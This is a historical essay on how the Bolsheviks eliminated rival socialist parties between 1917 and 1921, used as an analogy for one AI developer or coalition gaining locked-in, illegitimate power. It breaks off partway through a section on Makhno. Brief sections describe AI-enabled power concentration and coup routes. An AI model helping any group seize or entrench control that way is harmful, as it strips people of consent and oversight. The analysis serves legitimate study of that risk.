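# Bolshevik suppression of rival socialists after 1917 and the risk of one AI developer or coalition eliminating opposition to its control

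## The parties of 1917 and the question about AI

The Bolsheviks, a Marxist party led by Vladimir Lenin, seized power in Russia in the autumn of 1917. Over the next five years they suppressed every sizable rival on the Russian left, including groups that had helped them take power or had served in government with them, and they presented most of these steps as temporary emergency measures. Researchers who study advanced AI worry about an outcome that looks somewhat similar, in which a single company, or a small coalition of companies and officials, gains so much power that nobody can oppose it. Whether the similarity goes deeper depends on why the Bolsheviks acted as they did, which is hard to judge without knowing who the other parties were.

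Until February 1918 Russia used the Julian calendar, which ran thirteen days behind the Western one, so the "October Revolution" took place on 7 November in the Western calendar. Dates below are given in the Western calendar (New Style), followed by the Julian date (Old Style) in brackets where the two differ.

### Who the parties were

Strikes and an army mutiny in Petrograd, then the capital, brought down the tsar in March 1917 (February, Old Style). A Provisional Government of liberals and moderate conservatives took over and promised elections to a Constituent Assembly that would write a constitution. Public opinion moved quickly to the left, and by the autumn six political groups mattered.

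The Kadets, or Constitutional Democrats, were the liberals. They wanted a parliamentary republic and wanted to keep fighting Germany until victory. They held posts in the Provisional Government, but badly damaged their reputation in late summer by backing Lavr Kornilov, the army commander whose troops marched on Petrograd.

The Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs) were the peasants' party and the largest party, because most of the country were peasants. They wanted the land to pass from the landlords to the people who worked it, but their leaders supported the Provisional Government and asked peasants to wait for the Constituent Assembly. One wing, the Left SRs, lost patience with the delay and the war, but did not form a separate party until that autumn. The rest of the party, which was the larger part, became known as the Right SRs.

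The Mensheviks and Bolsheviks were both Marxists and had once been factions of a single party. The Mensheviks held that Russia was too backward for socialism and first needed a long period of capitalism and democracy, so joining a government with liberals made sense to them. A minority under Julius Martov, the Menshevik-Internationalists, disagreed and wanted a government of all the socialist parties. The Bolsheviks refused to support the Provisional Government. They promised immediate peace, land for the peasants, workers' control of the factories and the transfer of all power to the soviets, the elected councils of workers, soldiers and peasants.

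The anarchists wanted no government at all. The historian Paul Avrich (1967) recounts in *The Anarchists of the Russian Revolution* that within weeks of the tsar's fall they had founded federations in Petrograd and Moscow and set about dismantling what was left of the state. This made them useful allies for the Bolsheviks against the Provisional Government, but awkward ones once the Bolsheviks took power.

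*Governments, Parliaments and Parties (Russian Empire)* (2014), an article in the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, gives these figures for the four parties that kept a mass membership. The votes are from the Constituent Assembly election, which began on 25 November (12 November Old Style), less than three weeks after the Bolsheviks took power.

| Party | Members, autumn 1917 | Share of the vote |
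|---|---|---|
| SRs, both wings | 1,000,000 | 39.5% |
| Bolsheviks | 350,000 | 22.5% |
| Mensheviks | 200,000 | 3.2% |
| Kadets | about 70,000 | 4.5% |

National, religious and smaller socialist parties took the remaining 30 per cent. The membership numbers are rough. Other counts put SR membership at 700,000 to 800,000, and estimates of Bolshevik membership that autumn go as low as 200,000. The Left SRs have no separate line because the parties had drawn up their candidate lists before the split.

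National totals also don't show where each party was strong. The SRs were strongest in the villages. Nearly half of the Menshevik vote came from Georgia. The Bolsheviks won Petrograd and Moscow, about 42 per cent of the vote in the armed forces, and outright majorities in the Baltic Fleet and on the two fronts nearest the capital. The Bolsheviks therefore had the support of most of the soldiers and sailors close enough to reach the government buildings, though less than a quarter of the country backed them.

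### The soviets and the new government

More than 1,400 soviets existed by November 1917, and the most important was in Petrograd. In *Revolutions (Russian Empire)*, the historian Christopher Read (2014) notes that soldiers and sailors made up most of the Petrograd Soviet from the start, and that its leaders were mostly radical intellectuals. Read argues that the Soviet recognised the Provisional Government as the government and acted as a pressure group. He rejects the term "dual power", which many accounts use to describe the two as rival authorities in the months after the tsar's fall.

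Local soviets sent delegates to a national Congress of Soviets, whose party make-up changed quickly. The Kadet newspaper Rech', in *First All-Russian Congress of Soviets* (1917), listed 285 SRs, 248 Mensheviks, 105 Bolsheviks and one anarchist among the 882 full voting delegates in June. When the second congress met in November, the Bolsheviks had between 300 and 390 of roughly 650 to 670 delegates. Whether they needed the Left SRs for a majority depends on which count is right. The peasant soviets, where the SRs were strongest, held a separate congress.

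The Central Executive Committee and the Council of People's Commissars stood at the top of the new system, and both issued decrees against other parties. The committee acted as a legislature when the Congress was not in session. Article 12 of the first Soviet constitution, of July 1918, gives supreme power to the Congress and, between congresses, to the committee (Constitute Project, *Russian Federation 1918 Historical*, 1918). The Council, chaired by Lenin, was the government. The Cheka, or "Extraordinary Commission", was the political police.

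### The seizure of power

On 23 October (10 October) Lenin won a vote of ten to two in the Bolshevik Central Committee for an armed uprising. The two dissenters, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, made their objections public, but the Provisional Government still took no decisive measures, according to the historian Lewis Siegelbaum in *Bolsheviks Seize Power*. When its head, Alexander Kerensky, finally closed the Bolsheviks' printing press, he set off the uprising. Red Guards and soldiers under the Petrograd Soviet's Military Revolutionary Committee, which the Bolsheviks controlled, occupied the key points of the city, and the Second Congress of Soviets opened on the night of 7 November (25 October) while fighting continued. Its delegates first voted unanimously for Martov's proposal to negotiate a government of all the socialist parties. The Mensheviks, the Right SRs and the Bund, a Jewish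 socialist party, then walked out in protest at the uprising, as Leon Trotsky told them to join "the rubbish heap of history". The Left SRs stayed and later took 29 of the 101 seats on the new Central Executive Committee, but refused to enter the government without the other socialists. At four in the morning on 9 November (27 October), the congress approved a Council of People's Commissars made up only of Bolsheviks, according to the Presidential Library in *The Second All-Russian Soviet congress completed its work*.

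### The main steps of suppression, 1917–1922

- **9 November 1917 (27 October):** the Council of People's Commissars' *Decree on the Press* (1917) moves against hostile newspapers.
- **11 December 1917 (28 November):** the Council of People's Commissars, in *Arrest of Counter-Revolutionary Cadets* (1917), orders the arrest of the leaders of "a party of enemies of the people".
- **20 December 1917 (7 December):** the government founds the Cheka.
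- **19 January 1918 (6 January):** the government closes the Constituent Assembly after a single sitting.
- **11–12 April 1918:** the Cheka raids the anarchists' houses in Moscow.
- **14 June 1918:** the All-Russian Central Executive Committee of Soviets, in *Expulsion of Right Socialist Parties* (1918), expels the Mensheviks and Right SRs.
- **6–7 July 1918:** Left SRs kill the German ambassador and rise in Moscow; the Bolsheviks crush the revolt and arrest the party's congress delegates.
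- **26 November 1920:** the Red Army attacks Nestor Makhno's anarchist army in Ukraine, its ally until then.
- **Early 1921:** the government imprisons or exiles the leading Mensheviks and SRs.
- **16 March 1921:** the Bolsheviks' Tenth Party Congress bans factions inside the party itself.
- **June–August 1922:** a tribunal in Moscow tries the leaders of the SRs.

The suppression was uneven. The Left SRs joined the government in December 1917, a month after refusing to, and left it in March 1918 in protest at the peace treaty with Germany. Siegelbaum notes in *Destruction of the Non-Bolshevik Left* that the Mensheviks and Right SRs continued to take part in the soviets after their expulsion, kept a following in the trade unions and sent delegates to national congresses as late as 1920. No formal decree accompanied the arrests that eliminated both parties.

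### Frontier AI, lock-in and illegitimate power

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies, called developers in this report, build them, because the cost is so high. The computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse on the political and social problems that very fast AI progress would bring.

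In December 2026 three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available AI models. Meta and SpaceX's AI division compete with them. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but these are some months behind. The leading developers also have stronger unreleased models, so a public ranking understates what those developers can do.

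Lock-in means that those in control can't be removed or made to change course for a very long time, or ever. The Bolshevik party kept its monopoly on power for about seventy years and then lost it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could make a regime far more durable than that, chiefly because it could replace the supporters whom rulers now depend on and who can desert them.

An illegitimate concentration of power is control that someone gains or keeps by breaking or escaping the rules and consent that are supposed to limit it. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, considers a broader possibility, that a small number of people end up making all the important decisions about the future. It notes that the world is far from that today, since no country earns more than a quarter of global output and no company earns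 as much as one per cent. Some of the routes it describes, such as a coup that relies on military AI, are plainly illegitimate. But it also takes seriously the chance that a few owners could grow so rich, possibly without breaking any law, that governments stopped mattering much. It acknowledges that none of this may happen, for instance if competition stays strong and several developers stay roughly level.

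The definition has to include "escaping" as well as "breaking" because a group that controls the rule-making body can remove its opponents while following the rules. The Bolsheviks clearly did wrong when they closed the Constituent Assembly in 1918, overriding a national election. But five months later, the Central Executive Committee expelled the Mensheviks and Right SRs by resolution, and it was the proper legislature under the soviets' own arrangements.

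### Two questions

Historians differ on why the Bolsheviks eliminated their rivals. Some emphasize doctrine, arguing that Lenin did not intend to share power and said so early. Others stress the civil war and the economic collapse, which would have pushed any government towards harsh measures. The party's limited support could also explain a good deal, since a party that had won 22.5 per cent of the vote could not hold free elections, or rely on partners for long, without a serious risk of losing office.

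None of these explanations fully fits the record. The press decree came two days after the seizure of power, before the civil war had properly begun, and the ban on factions came after the main anti-Bolshevik armies had lost. This timing weakens the case for blaming the war alone, although the government did face strikes and a naval mutiny in early 1921. Doctrine is also hard to blame because the party did not agree on it. According to Siegelbaum, most Bolsheviks favoured an all-socialist coalition before the uprising. When the majority of the Central Committee rejected one in November, five of its members resigned rather than "bear responsibility for this fatal policy".

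The Russian evidence cannot settle whether the same causes could operate among AI developers. The Bolsheviks took over a state that had nearly stopped functioning, and then had an army and a political police. A developer in 2026 has investors, customers and competitors, and works under governments that can still use the police against it. But the history can suggest where to look. If doctrine drove the suppression, we should examine what the heads of AI companies believe about who can be trusted with the technology. If the emergency drove it, we should ask who might gain from the restrictions that claims of AI danger justify, as well as whether those claims are true. The arithmetic is in some ways the most worrying explanation, because it requires only a group strong enough to do without its partners, with no need for fanatics or a war.

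## The press decree and the closing of the Constituent Assembly, 1917–1918

On 9 November (27 October), the day it took office, the Bolshevik government issued one decree on holding the Constituent Assembly elections and another restricting the press. The Marxists Internet Archive's *Decrees and documents of the Russian Revolution* lists both under that date. By late January the government had closed the Assembly and was tightening the press restrictions it had called temporary.

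### The Decree on the Press

The Bolsheviks began closing newspapers before any law allowed it. During the uprising they seized the presses of the newspaper Russkaya Volya, and a day later their Military Revolutionary Committee temporarily banned "bourgeois" papers, according to the historian Kenez (1981) in *Lenin and the Freedom of the Press*. The press decree gave these measures a legal basis and tried to answer the protests against them. In its preamble, the Council of People's Commissars argued that the rich owned most of the press, so press freedom in practice meant their freedom to mislead everyone else. The Council said hostile newspapers were as dangerous as bombs at such a moment, but promised the press complete freedom under the most progressive law possible once the new order was secure.

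Three short clauses followed. The first allowed the government to close a paper for calling for open resistance or insubordination, for sowing sedition through slanderous distortion of the facts, or for inciting crime. Many governments forbid calls for resistance and incitement to crime during an armed revolt, although "insubordination" was a broad word when civil servants were refusing to work for the Bolsheviks. The slander ground depended almost entirely on who decided what was slanderous. The second clause gave that decision to the Council of People's Commissars alone, which could close a paper "temporarily or permanently". Ministers would therefore judge whether a paper's criticism of them was true, and the editor had no court to appeal to.

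The third clause was a sunset clause, which ends a measure on a fixed date or when a stated condition is met. The Council called the rules temporary and promised to repeal them by special decree "as soon as normal conditions of social life set in".

Nothing in the clause could force the repeal. It set no date, and nobody had defined normal conditions, so an editor couldn't prove that they had returned. The special decree would also have to come from the same Council that was closing the papers, and a government with enemies can always point to them as proof that conditions aren't normal yet. The Bolsheviks never passed the promised press law and instead regulated newspapers through a long series of separate orders. The first Soviet law to guarantee a free press dates from June 1990.

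### The talks on an all-socialist government

How long the emergency lasted would depend largely on who sat in the government. The historian Rabinowitch (2010) argues that the Bolsheviks owed much of their success in 1917 to their programme of handing power to multi-party soviets until the Constituent Assembly met, and that Petrograd's workers, soldiers and sailors were strongly attached to this idea. It is less clear whether "soviet power" also promised every socialist party a place in the cabinet. An essay in the Marxist journal Historical Materialism treats that as one definition among others.

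The railway workers' union wanted such a cabinet. Its executive committee, known as Vikzhel, threatened a national rail strike from midnight on 11 November (29 October) unless the socialist parties negotiated. A strike would have stopped trains carrying food and troops.

Neither side negotiated willingly. Kerensky was advancing on Petrograd with loyal troops, so the Mensheviks and Right SRs at first demanded a government without Bolsheviks. His advance also meant that the Bolsheviks, whose delegation Kamenev led, were at their most flexible. By 13 November (31 October) the negotiators had a provisional deal. The SR leader Viktor Chernov would head a government without Lenin or Trotsky, the Bolsheviks would hold several important ministries, and the cabinet would answer to a new council that included city councils and trade unions as well as the soviets.

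By the next day, however, Kerensky's troops had fallen back and the Bolsheviks were winning in Moscow. Trotsky later published a record of that day's meeting of the Bolshevik Central Committee, in which Lenin says he cannot even speak seriously about conciliation with the Mensheviks and SRs. Trotsky had a motive for printing it, since Lenin goes on to call him the best of Bolsheviks, but the record fits the committee's vote to continue the talks on conditions that the other parties were very unlikely to accept. The Soviet editors of Lenin's *Speeches at a Meeting of the C.C.* (1929), who call Kamenev's conduct treacherous, write that the committee let its delegates continue only to show that a coalition was hopeless and so end the negotiations.

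Lenin (1917), in *Central Committee Rejects Socialist Coalition*, argued against sharing power in a resolution of 15 November (2 November). He said that the Second Congress of Soviets had expelled nobody and that its majority had entrusted power to a purely Bolshevik government. He added that the parties that had walked out were free to return, and that the Left SRs had turned down an offer of seats. In his view, if the majority gave way to a minority's threats, it would abandon democracy and invite further ultimatums.

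This is partly fair. The Mensheviks and Right SRs had chosen to leave the congress, and telling its largest party to drop its leader was asking a lot. But before the walkout the same congress had backed talks on an all-socialist government. And a majority in a congress of soviets did not establish majority support in the country, which the Assembly election was about to measure.

Kamenev's group kept looking for a compromise, and on 16 November the majority of the Central Committee told them to submit. The next day five members resigned: Kamenev, Zinoviev, Alexei Rykov, Vladimir Milyutin and Viktor Nogin. They wrote in *Resignations from the Bolshevik Central Committee* (Zinoviev and Kamenev, 1917) that only a government of all the soviet parties could stop the bloodshed, hold off famine, defeat the rebel Cossack general Alexei Kaledin and call the Constituent Assembly on time. They also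 believed that a large part of the workers and soldiers agreed with them.

The resignations probably helped Lenin. His resolution of 15 November had passed by a single vote, and with five opponents gone he had a safe majority. He replied in public that nobody else could claim to be the soviet government until a new congress met, the soviets held fresh elections or the Central Executive Committee formed a different cabinet. On 12 December (29 November) the Central Committee considered a request from four of the five to return. Lenin proposed replying in writing that "we are not taking them back".

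### The debate of 17 November

Kenez points out that whether to restrict the press and whether to form a coalition were almost the same question, because the Bolsheviks could hardly close the moderate socialists' newspapers while inviting those same socialists into the government. The Central Executive Committee debated the decree on 17 November (4 November), the day of the resignations, and its minutes are in *Bolshevik Debates on Censorship* (1917).

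Yuri Larin, a Bolshevik, moved to repeal the decree. He accepted that the closures had been justifiable during the fighting but thought they no longer were, with an election about to start. His motion would also have forbidden any act of political repression without the approval of a special tribunal, whose members the committee would choose in proportion to each party's strength. The tribunal could also reverse past closures and arrests. The decree provided for no such body outside the government with the power to overrule it.

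The Left SRs supported repeal. Boris Kamkov reminded the Bolsheviks that the Left SRs had protested with them when earlier governments closed Bolshevik papers. Vladimir Karelin thought censorship would make the forbidden opinions more attractive, and that people who fear minority opinions must suspect their own are weak. Boris Malkin, editor of the official newspaper Izvestia, now looks the most perceptive. He said he had taken the repression for the panic of a party isolated at the moment of victory, but Lenin and Trotsky were now providing a theory to justify it.

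Trotsky first argued that nobody could expect a government to tolerate the enemy's newspapers during a civil war, and that things would be different after victory. He then added that even after victory the press could not return to capitalist ownership. Lenin (1917), in *Meeting of the All-Russia Central Executive Committee, November 17, 1917*, was blunter: "To tolerate the existence of these papers is to cease being a socialist." He pointed out that the Bolsheviks had said before taking power that they would close the bourgeois press, and that the revolution of March 1917 had closed the tsarist papers without much complaint from socialists.

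These are two different arguments, and the second makes the sunset clause meaningless. If private newspapers were wrong in principle, and not only in wartime, the return of normal conditions would not bring them back. The Bolshevik resolution, which Varlam Avanesov moved, took the second view. It treated the closures as more than a military necessity, as "an essential transitional measure" towards a new kind of press, and condemned any return of the presses to their owners as counter-revolutionary. The Bolsheviks had promised complete press freedom only eight days earlier, and they were now asking the legislature to rule out the most obvious way of providing it.

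The Bolsheviks proposed that the state take over the presses and newsprint and share them among parties in proportion to their supporters, which was still some way from a monopoly. Lenin suggested using election results to work out the shares. The Left SRs doubted that this was practical. The scheme would also have become awkward for the Bolsheviks within weeks, since the SRs won the Assembly election and would have had the largest claim on the newsprint. The government never carried it out.

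Larin's motion lost by 31 votes to 22, and Avanesov's resolution passed by 34 to 24 with one abstention. The Left SRs then withdrew their people from the Military Revolutionary Committee and other responsible posts. Nogin, Rykov, Milyutin and Ivan Teodorovich resigned as ministers, and lesser officials, including the commissar for the press, joined them. In *Disintegration of the Soviet Government*, Nogin, Rykov and colleagues (1917) predicted that a purely Bolshevik government could maintain itself "only by means of political terror".

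At the same sitting, the Left SRs raised a complaint that would matter more in the long run. They asked why the Council was issuing decrees that the Central Executive Committee had never discussed, although the Congress of Soviets had made the government answerable to the committee. Lenin replied that the situation allowed no time for formalities and that the committee could always dismiss ministers. A Bolshevik resolution gave the Council the right to issue urgent decrees without prior discussion. According to an editorial note on Lenin's speeches, the Left SRs objected that the commissars were interested parties and should not vote. Lenin and Trotsky announced that they would vote anyway. The resolution passed its first vote by 25 to 23, so if both men voted for it, as they surely did, it would have tied without them. It then passed a roll-call vote by 29 to 23. From then on, the committee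 could still remove the government but could no longer stop an urgent decree beforehand.

### What happened to the newspapers

The Bolsheviks could not yet silence even the papers they wanted to close. Kenez describes papers reopening under new names as fast as the authorities closed them. The Kadets' Rech', for example, appeared under five titles within a few weeks. The printers' union voted 171 to 69 to threaten a strike against the decree, but the strike never happened because the union had a large Bolshevik minority and unemployment was so high. In Moscow, where the fighting had been heavier than in Petrograd, the local Military Revolutionary Committee let every paper publish and banned only calls for armed struggle.

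Confiscating presses worked better than banning individual newspapers. The government had confiscated 30 presses by the end of 1917 and 90 by the end of 1918, and it gave many of them to its own papers. In January 1918 it set up a tribunal to try the press for publishing false or distorted facts, according to the Presidential Library's *Decree on Press was adopted*. But Kenez found that when the commissar of justice, a Left SR, wrote rules for press tribunals that the Bolsheviks thought too lenient, they bypassed him by using the political police. The Council of People's Commissars settled the resulting dispute in favour of the police.

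The last liberal and socialist papers closed between June and August 1918. Kenez thinks this happened partly because the civil war was growing and partly because the Bolsheviks now had the strength to do it. He also thinks they would soon have lost power if they had allowed free criticism. He may well be right, but then the return of normal conditions would not have helped the newspapers, because the danger to the Bolsheviks came from the papers' readers. The government experimented once, in early 1919, by letting some opposition papers reopen. The SRs' Delo Naroda quickly reached a circulation of 100,000, according to *Revolution, Civil War, and the Formation of Bolshevik Anti-Free Press Discourse, 1917-1922*. The political police shut it after ten issues.

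### The Kadets and the Cheka

The Kadets were the first party the Bolsheviks outlawed. The decree of 11 December (28 November) ordered the arrest of the party's leaders for trial by revolutionary tribunals, and required local soviets to keep the rest of the party under watch. The stated reason was the party's link to Kaledin's revolt. This had some basis, since the Kadet leader Pavel Milyukov had gone south to help organise the anti-Bolshevik forces, but the decree applied to everyone in the party's leading bodies, whatever they had personally done. The government issued it on the day originally set for the Constituent Assembly to open, and some of the people arrested were members-elect. The next day the government dismissed the commission running the election.

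Few socialists had much sympathy for the Kadets, which made them an easy party for the Bolsheviks to suppress first. The Left SRs objected but joined the government that same month.

On 20 December (7 December) the government founded the Cheka. Latsis, one of its leaders, defended the decision in *Why the Cheka was Created* (1921). He wrote that the government faced sabotage by officials, risings by officers, a planned rail strike and a German advance on the capital, and that it needed an organisation to protect the rear of the Red Army. But Russia had signed an armistice with Germany five days before the Cheka was founded, the Germans did not advance on Petrograd until February, and the decree forming the Red Army dates from late January. Latsis seems to have used the dangers of 1918 to explain a decision made in 1917. The sabotage and the risings were real, though, and the civil servants'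 strike was probably the immediate cause.

The commission's first tasks were to stop counter-revolution and sabotage and to hand suspects to the revolutionary courts. Latsis says its duties later grew to include fighting profiteering, banditry and negligence at work. He also lists the Mensheviks and Right SRs among the enemies who, in his view, made the commission necessary.

### The Constituent Assembly

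About 48 million people voted for the Constituent Assembly. The SRs won roughly 19 million votes and the Bolsheviks 11 million. Seat counts differ slightly. In one widely used count of 707 members, the Right SRs had 370, the Bolsheviks 175, the Left SRs 40, the Kadets 17 and the Mensheviks 16, and national parties held most of the rest. The Right SRs had a majority on their own, while the Bolsheviks and Left SRs, then in government together, had 30 per cent of the seats.

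Lenin argued in theses that Pravda printed on 26 December (13 December) that the election result did not reflect what people wanted. Because the SR lists predated the party's split, a peasant who backed the Left SRs and the new government often had to vote for a list full of the government's opponents. Voting had also begun before much of the country knew what it had done about land and peace. Lenin made the broader claim that soviets were a higher form of democracy than any parliament. Workers and peasants chose their own delegates and could recall them at any time, so a soviet could reflect a change of opinion years before a parliament would. He concluded that in a civil war the interests of the revolution stood above the Assembly's formal rights.

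The point about the lists has some force, because the Left SRs outnumbered the Right SRs at a national congress of peasant soviets that opened in late November. The governing parties would have had a majority in the Assembly if 139 of the Right SRs' 370 seats, a little over a third, had gone to the Left SRs. Nobody can rule that out. In *The Origin of the Communist Autocracy*, Schapiro (1955) calls the SRs' victory outstanding but their following politically immature, because most peasants knew little about the central government and cared even less about it.

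But out-of-date lists are a reason to hold another election. Rosa Luxemburg, a German Marxist who supported the October Revolution, argued from prison in Germany in 1918 that if the Assembly no longer reflected the country, the Bolsheviks should have called a new vote without delay. The Marxists Internet Archive lists a Bolshevik decree on the right to call re-elections, dated 6 December (23 November) 1917. Lenin's theses did mention new elections, but he wanted the Assembly to recognise soviet power first, which would have settled the main question before the vote. The government never held the election.

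The claim about soviets has a similar weakness. The right to recall a delegate is useful only if voters can hear from other parties and choose them, and the government was already closing those parties' newspapers. The soviets also did not represent people equally. The constitution of July 1918 gave the national congress one delegate for every 25,000 voters in the towns but only one for every 125,000 inhabitants in the provinces, where the SRs had most of their support.

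On 16 January (3 January), two days before the Assembly met, the Central Executive Committee declared that all power belonged to the soviets and that it would treat any attempt to take over state functions as counter-revolution. On 18 January (5 January), a crowd that included many factory workers marched through Petrograd in support of the Assembly. Soldiers and Red Guards fired on the crowd. Counts of the dead range from about ten to more than twenty. In his newspaper, the writer Maxim Gorky, a socialist who had known Lenin for years, compared the shooting to Bloody Sunday in 1905, when the tsar's troops fired on unarmed workers in the same city. The government closed the paper that July.

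The Assembly opened that afternoon and elected Chernov as its chairman by 244 votes to about 150. The Bolsheviks asked it to endorse a declaration that recognised soviet power. The Assembly voted by a margin of around a hundred not to debate the declaration first, and the Bolsheviks walked out. The Left SRs followed some hours later. The remaining members passed resolutions on land and peace until nearly five in the morning, when the sailor who commanded the guard told Chernov to end the sitting because his men were tired. Troops kept the members out when they returned later that day, and the Central Executive Committee passed the decree of dissolution that night. On the following night sailors murdered two of the arrested Kadet leaders, both elected members of the Assembly, in their hospital beds.

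In November the Second Congress of Soviets had set up the Council of People's Commissars as a provisional government, to rule until the Constituent Assembly met. Unlike the press decree's limit, this one depended on a definite, public event. In late January the Third Congress of Soviets approved the Assembly's dissolution, and the word "provisional" disappeared from the government's title.

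## Allies turned enemies: the anarchists and the Left SRs, 1918–1921

Anatoly Zhelezniakov, an anarchist sailor from the Kronstadt naval base, told Chernov to end the Constituent Assembly's only sitting. Less than three months later, Bolshevik troops fired artillery at anarchist houses in Moscow.

Anarchists had fought beside the Bolsheviks from the beginning. At least four of them sat on the Military Revolutionary Committee that ran the uprising in Petrograd, according to Avrich. Anarchist thinkers had warned against political coups, but the anarchists joined this one because they believed captured power could be broken up and dispersed. They began protesting a day later, when the Bolsheviks announced an all-Bolshevik government.

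The Left SRs condemned the uprising but helped the new government politically. They stayed in the Second Congress of Soviets when the other socialists walked out, and soon brought the government a peasant following, which it badly lacked. The historian Cinnella (1997), in *The Tragedy of the Russian Revolution*, cites a count of only 4,122 Bolshevik party members in the farming areas at the start of 1918. He thinks the Bolsheviks would quickly have lost power without the Left SRs.

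### The Moscow raids of April 1918

Both groups turned against the government over the Brest-Litovsk treaty of 3 March 1918, in which the Bolsheviks accepted harsh German terms in return for peace. The anarchists wanted to fight on as guerrillas. Their local clubs formed armed detachments called Black Guards, partly to fight the Germans and partly, Avrich says, to discourage the government from moving against them. In Moscow the anarchist federation had taken over the old Merchants' Club, renamed it the House of Anarchy, and started a daily newspaper, Anarkhiia. A report in The Press' *Russian Affairs* (1918) put the number of anarchists in the city at 6,000. The Bolsheviks had fewer than 8,000 party members there.

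The Cheka (1918) described its operation against the anarchists in a communiqué that the government newspaper Izvestiia printed on 13 April. On 11 April it held a special meeting with representatives of several government departments and of every ward in Moscow. They decided to disarm the "robber bands" at once and drew up a detailed plan. That evening the Cheka told the district soviets about the operation, surrounded some districts with troops, set up machine guns and made the first arrests. At midnight it placed armoured cars opposite the anarchists' houses, ordered the people inside to hand over their weapons and gave them five minutes to decide. Most surrendered. Three houses put up serious resistance: the House of Anarchy on Malaya Dmitrovka and houses on Povarskaya and Donskaya Streets.

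Gregory Maximoff, an anarchist editor whom soldiers seized in the street that night, gave a different account in 1940, reprinted by the Kate Sharpley Library as *The True Reasons For The Anarchist Raids*. He wrote that some residents woke to the noise with no idea who was attacking, and that the workers in the Donskaya Street house resisted so fiercely because they thought the soldiers were Whites, the conservative forces fighting the Bolsheviks.

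Writers on both sides give conflicting figures for the raids. Victor Serge, a former anarchist who joined the Bolsheviks, defended the operation. In *Year One of the Russian Revolution* (1930), he counts 5,000 troops, 27 captured houses and 500 arrests, and says the anarchists had twenty minutes to surrender. Ovsyannikov (2025), in *Anarchy and Theatre, Theatre and Anarchy*, puts the arrests at about 600, while the newspaper report of May 1918 gave 400. The number of dead is much less certain. Serge writes of a few dozen killed and wounded in total, with no known anarchist among the dead. The Anarchist Library's *April 2018* (2018), an account hostile to the Bolsheviks, reports dozens killed in raids on 26 buildings, but it may count the wounded as dead.

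In the communiqué, the Cheka called its targets "criminal elements" who hid their crimes "under the flag of anarchism", and it put the word "anarchists" in quotation marks. This wording made the raids look like ordinary policing and let the government avoid an argument about the treaty or about whether commissars should run the country.

But the Cheka's men occupied every mansion where anarchists lived, arrested whoever they found there and sorted them afterwards, rather than singling out suspected robbers. Ovsyannikov describes one prisoner, Savely Khodes, a fifteen-year-old who had come from Samara with a detachment that wanted to fight the Germans. The authorities questioned him and released him as an "ideological anarchist". They also suspended the anarchist newspapers, which suggests they were not only looking for thieves.

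The sorting was crude. According to Maximoff, the government invited robbery victims to pick out the bandits, and many who came were well-to-do. The owner of a confiscated mansion would probably have called anyone living in it a robber, even though the Moscow Soviet had helped the anarchists take such houses. Maximoff says the federation had its own desk at the Soviet, where one of its members issued the seizure orders. An old revolutionary named Khodounov was among the men identified as bandits. The guards killed him, allegedly while he was trying to escape.

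Three weeks after the raids, the federation was still demanding that the government either charge the remaining prisoners or release them. *From the Moscow Federation of Anarchist Groups* (1918), printed in its newspaper Anarkhiia, included a declaration by 25 of the prisoners, who were on the third day of a hunger strike. They did not deny that the Cheka had caught some criminals, but said that they themselves had "nothing in common with perpetrators of criminal acts". The historian Anatoly Dubovik has identified a few of them, including a baker and a schoolteacher. A third, Kondratiev, was the secretary of an anarchist group and had taken part in "expropriations", the anarchists' word for taking property by force. The two sides were more or less arguing about whether doing so made someone like him a bandit.

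### How much banditry there was

Serge took his best evidence from the anarchists themselves. On 1 April the federation announced in Anarkhiia that unknown people were making arrests and extorting money in its name. The same day, the Black Guards' staff disowned any operation without an order signed by at least three of its members. Serge also quotes General Goppers, a White officer with no obvious reason to help the Bolsheviks' case, who recalled that his secret organisation had lodged sixty or seventy men in the anarchist clubs by early April. The anarchists refused on principle to turn anyone away, so criminals and conspirators could join easily.

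There was banditry, but nobody has shown how much. Maximoff claims that hold-ups were rare around the federation's headquarters and common elsewhere in the city. The most spectacular robberies came later in 1918, when forty anarchists held up a state bank and an insurance company and took several million roubles. These men had gone underground because of the raids and wanted the money for an uprising in German-occupied Ukraine. Their robberies show what some anarchists were willing to do, but they can't justify arrests made months earlier.

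Neither Serge nor Maximoff thought robbery was the main reason for the raids. Serge considered the anarchists' propaganda harmless, but he was concerned about several thousand men, most of them armed and under nobody's control, in the capital during a famine. He had also heard that the federation's leaders had discussed a rising and that two influential speakers had argued against it. Maximoff thought the Bolsheviks feared an armed rival, a growing movement and guerrillas who might provoke the Germans.

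The French writer Daniel Guerin, in *Anarchists, Bolsheviks and Serge*, dismissed Serge's book as largely a justification of what the Bolsheviks did to the soviets. That seems too quick, because the argument about weapons is serious and few governments would have tolerated the Black Guards for long. But while that argument supports disarming them, it does not explain why the Cheka held people for weeks without charge or told the public they were criminals.

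Serge insists that the Bolsheviks let the anarchists keep their clubs and press once they had given up their guns, and he is partly right. Maximoff remembered Anarkhiia being closed for more than a month, but it was publishing again by 4 May, when it printed the prisoners' declaration. Similar raids followed in Petrograd and other cities, however, and the anarchist Voline (1947), in *The Unknown Revolution*, describes the surviving organisations as pale shadows of what they had been. He also says Trotsky boasted that the government had rid Russia of anarchism "with an iron broom". Voline was an enemy of the Bolsheviks and was writing long afterwards, but if Trotsky did say it, he had dropped the claim that the targets were only pretending to be anarchists.

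The Left SRs did nothing to stop the raids. They had left the cabinet a month earlier but still held posts in the Cheka, and Serge says they gave at least tacit consent. Maximoff accuses them of joining the press campaign against the anarchists.

### Makhno in Ukraine

Most anarchists nevertheless sided with the Bolsheviks in the civil war because they expected worse from the Whites. In August 1919 Lenin counted such people among "the most dedicated supporters of Soviet power" (Avrich 1968, *Russian Anarchists and the Civil War*). A minority fought the Bolsheviks. In September 1919 an underground group bombed the party's Moscow headquarters, killing 12 people and wounding 55.

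The most important anarchist ally was Nestor Makhno, who led a peasant army in south-eastern Ukraine that numbered in the tens of thousands at its height. It moved fast, on horseback and in light carts carrying machine guns, and villages supplied it with food and fresh horses. The Bolsheviks wanted its help against the Whites but disliked that it was independent and attracted peasants the Red Army hoped to recruit.

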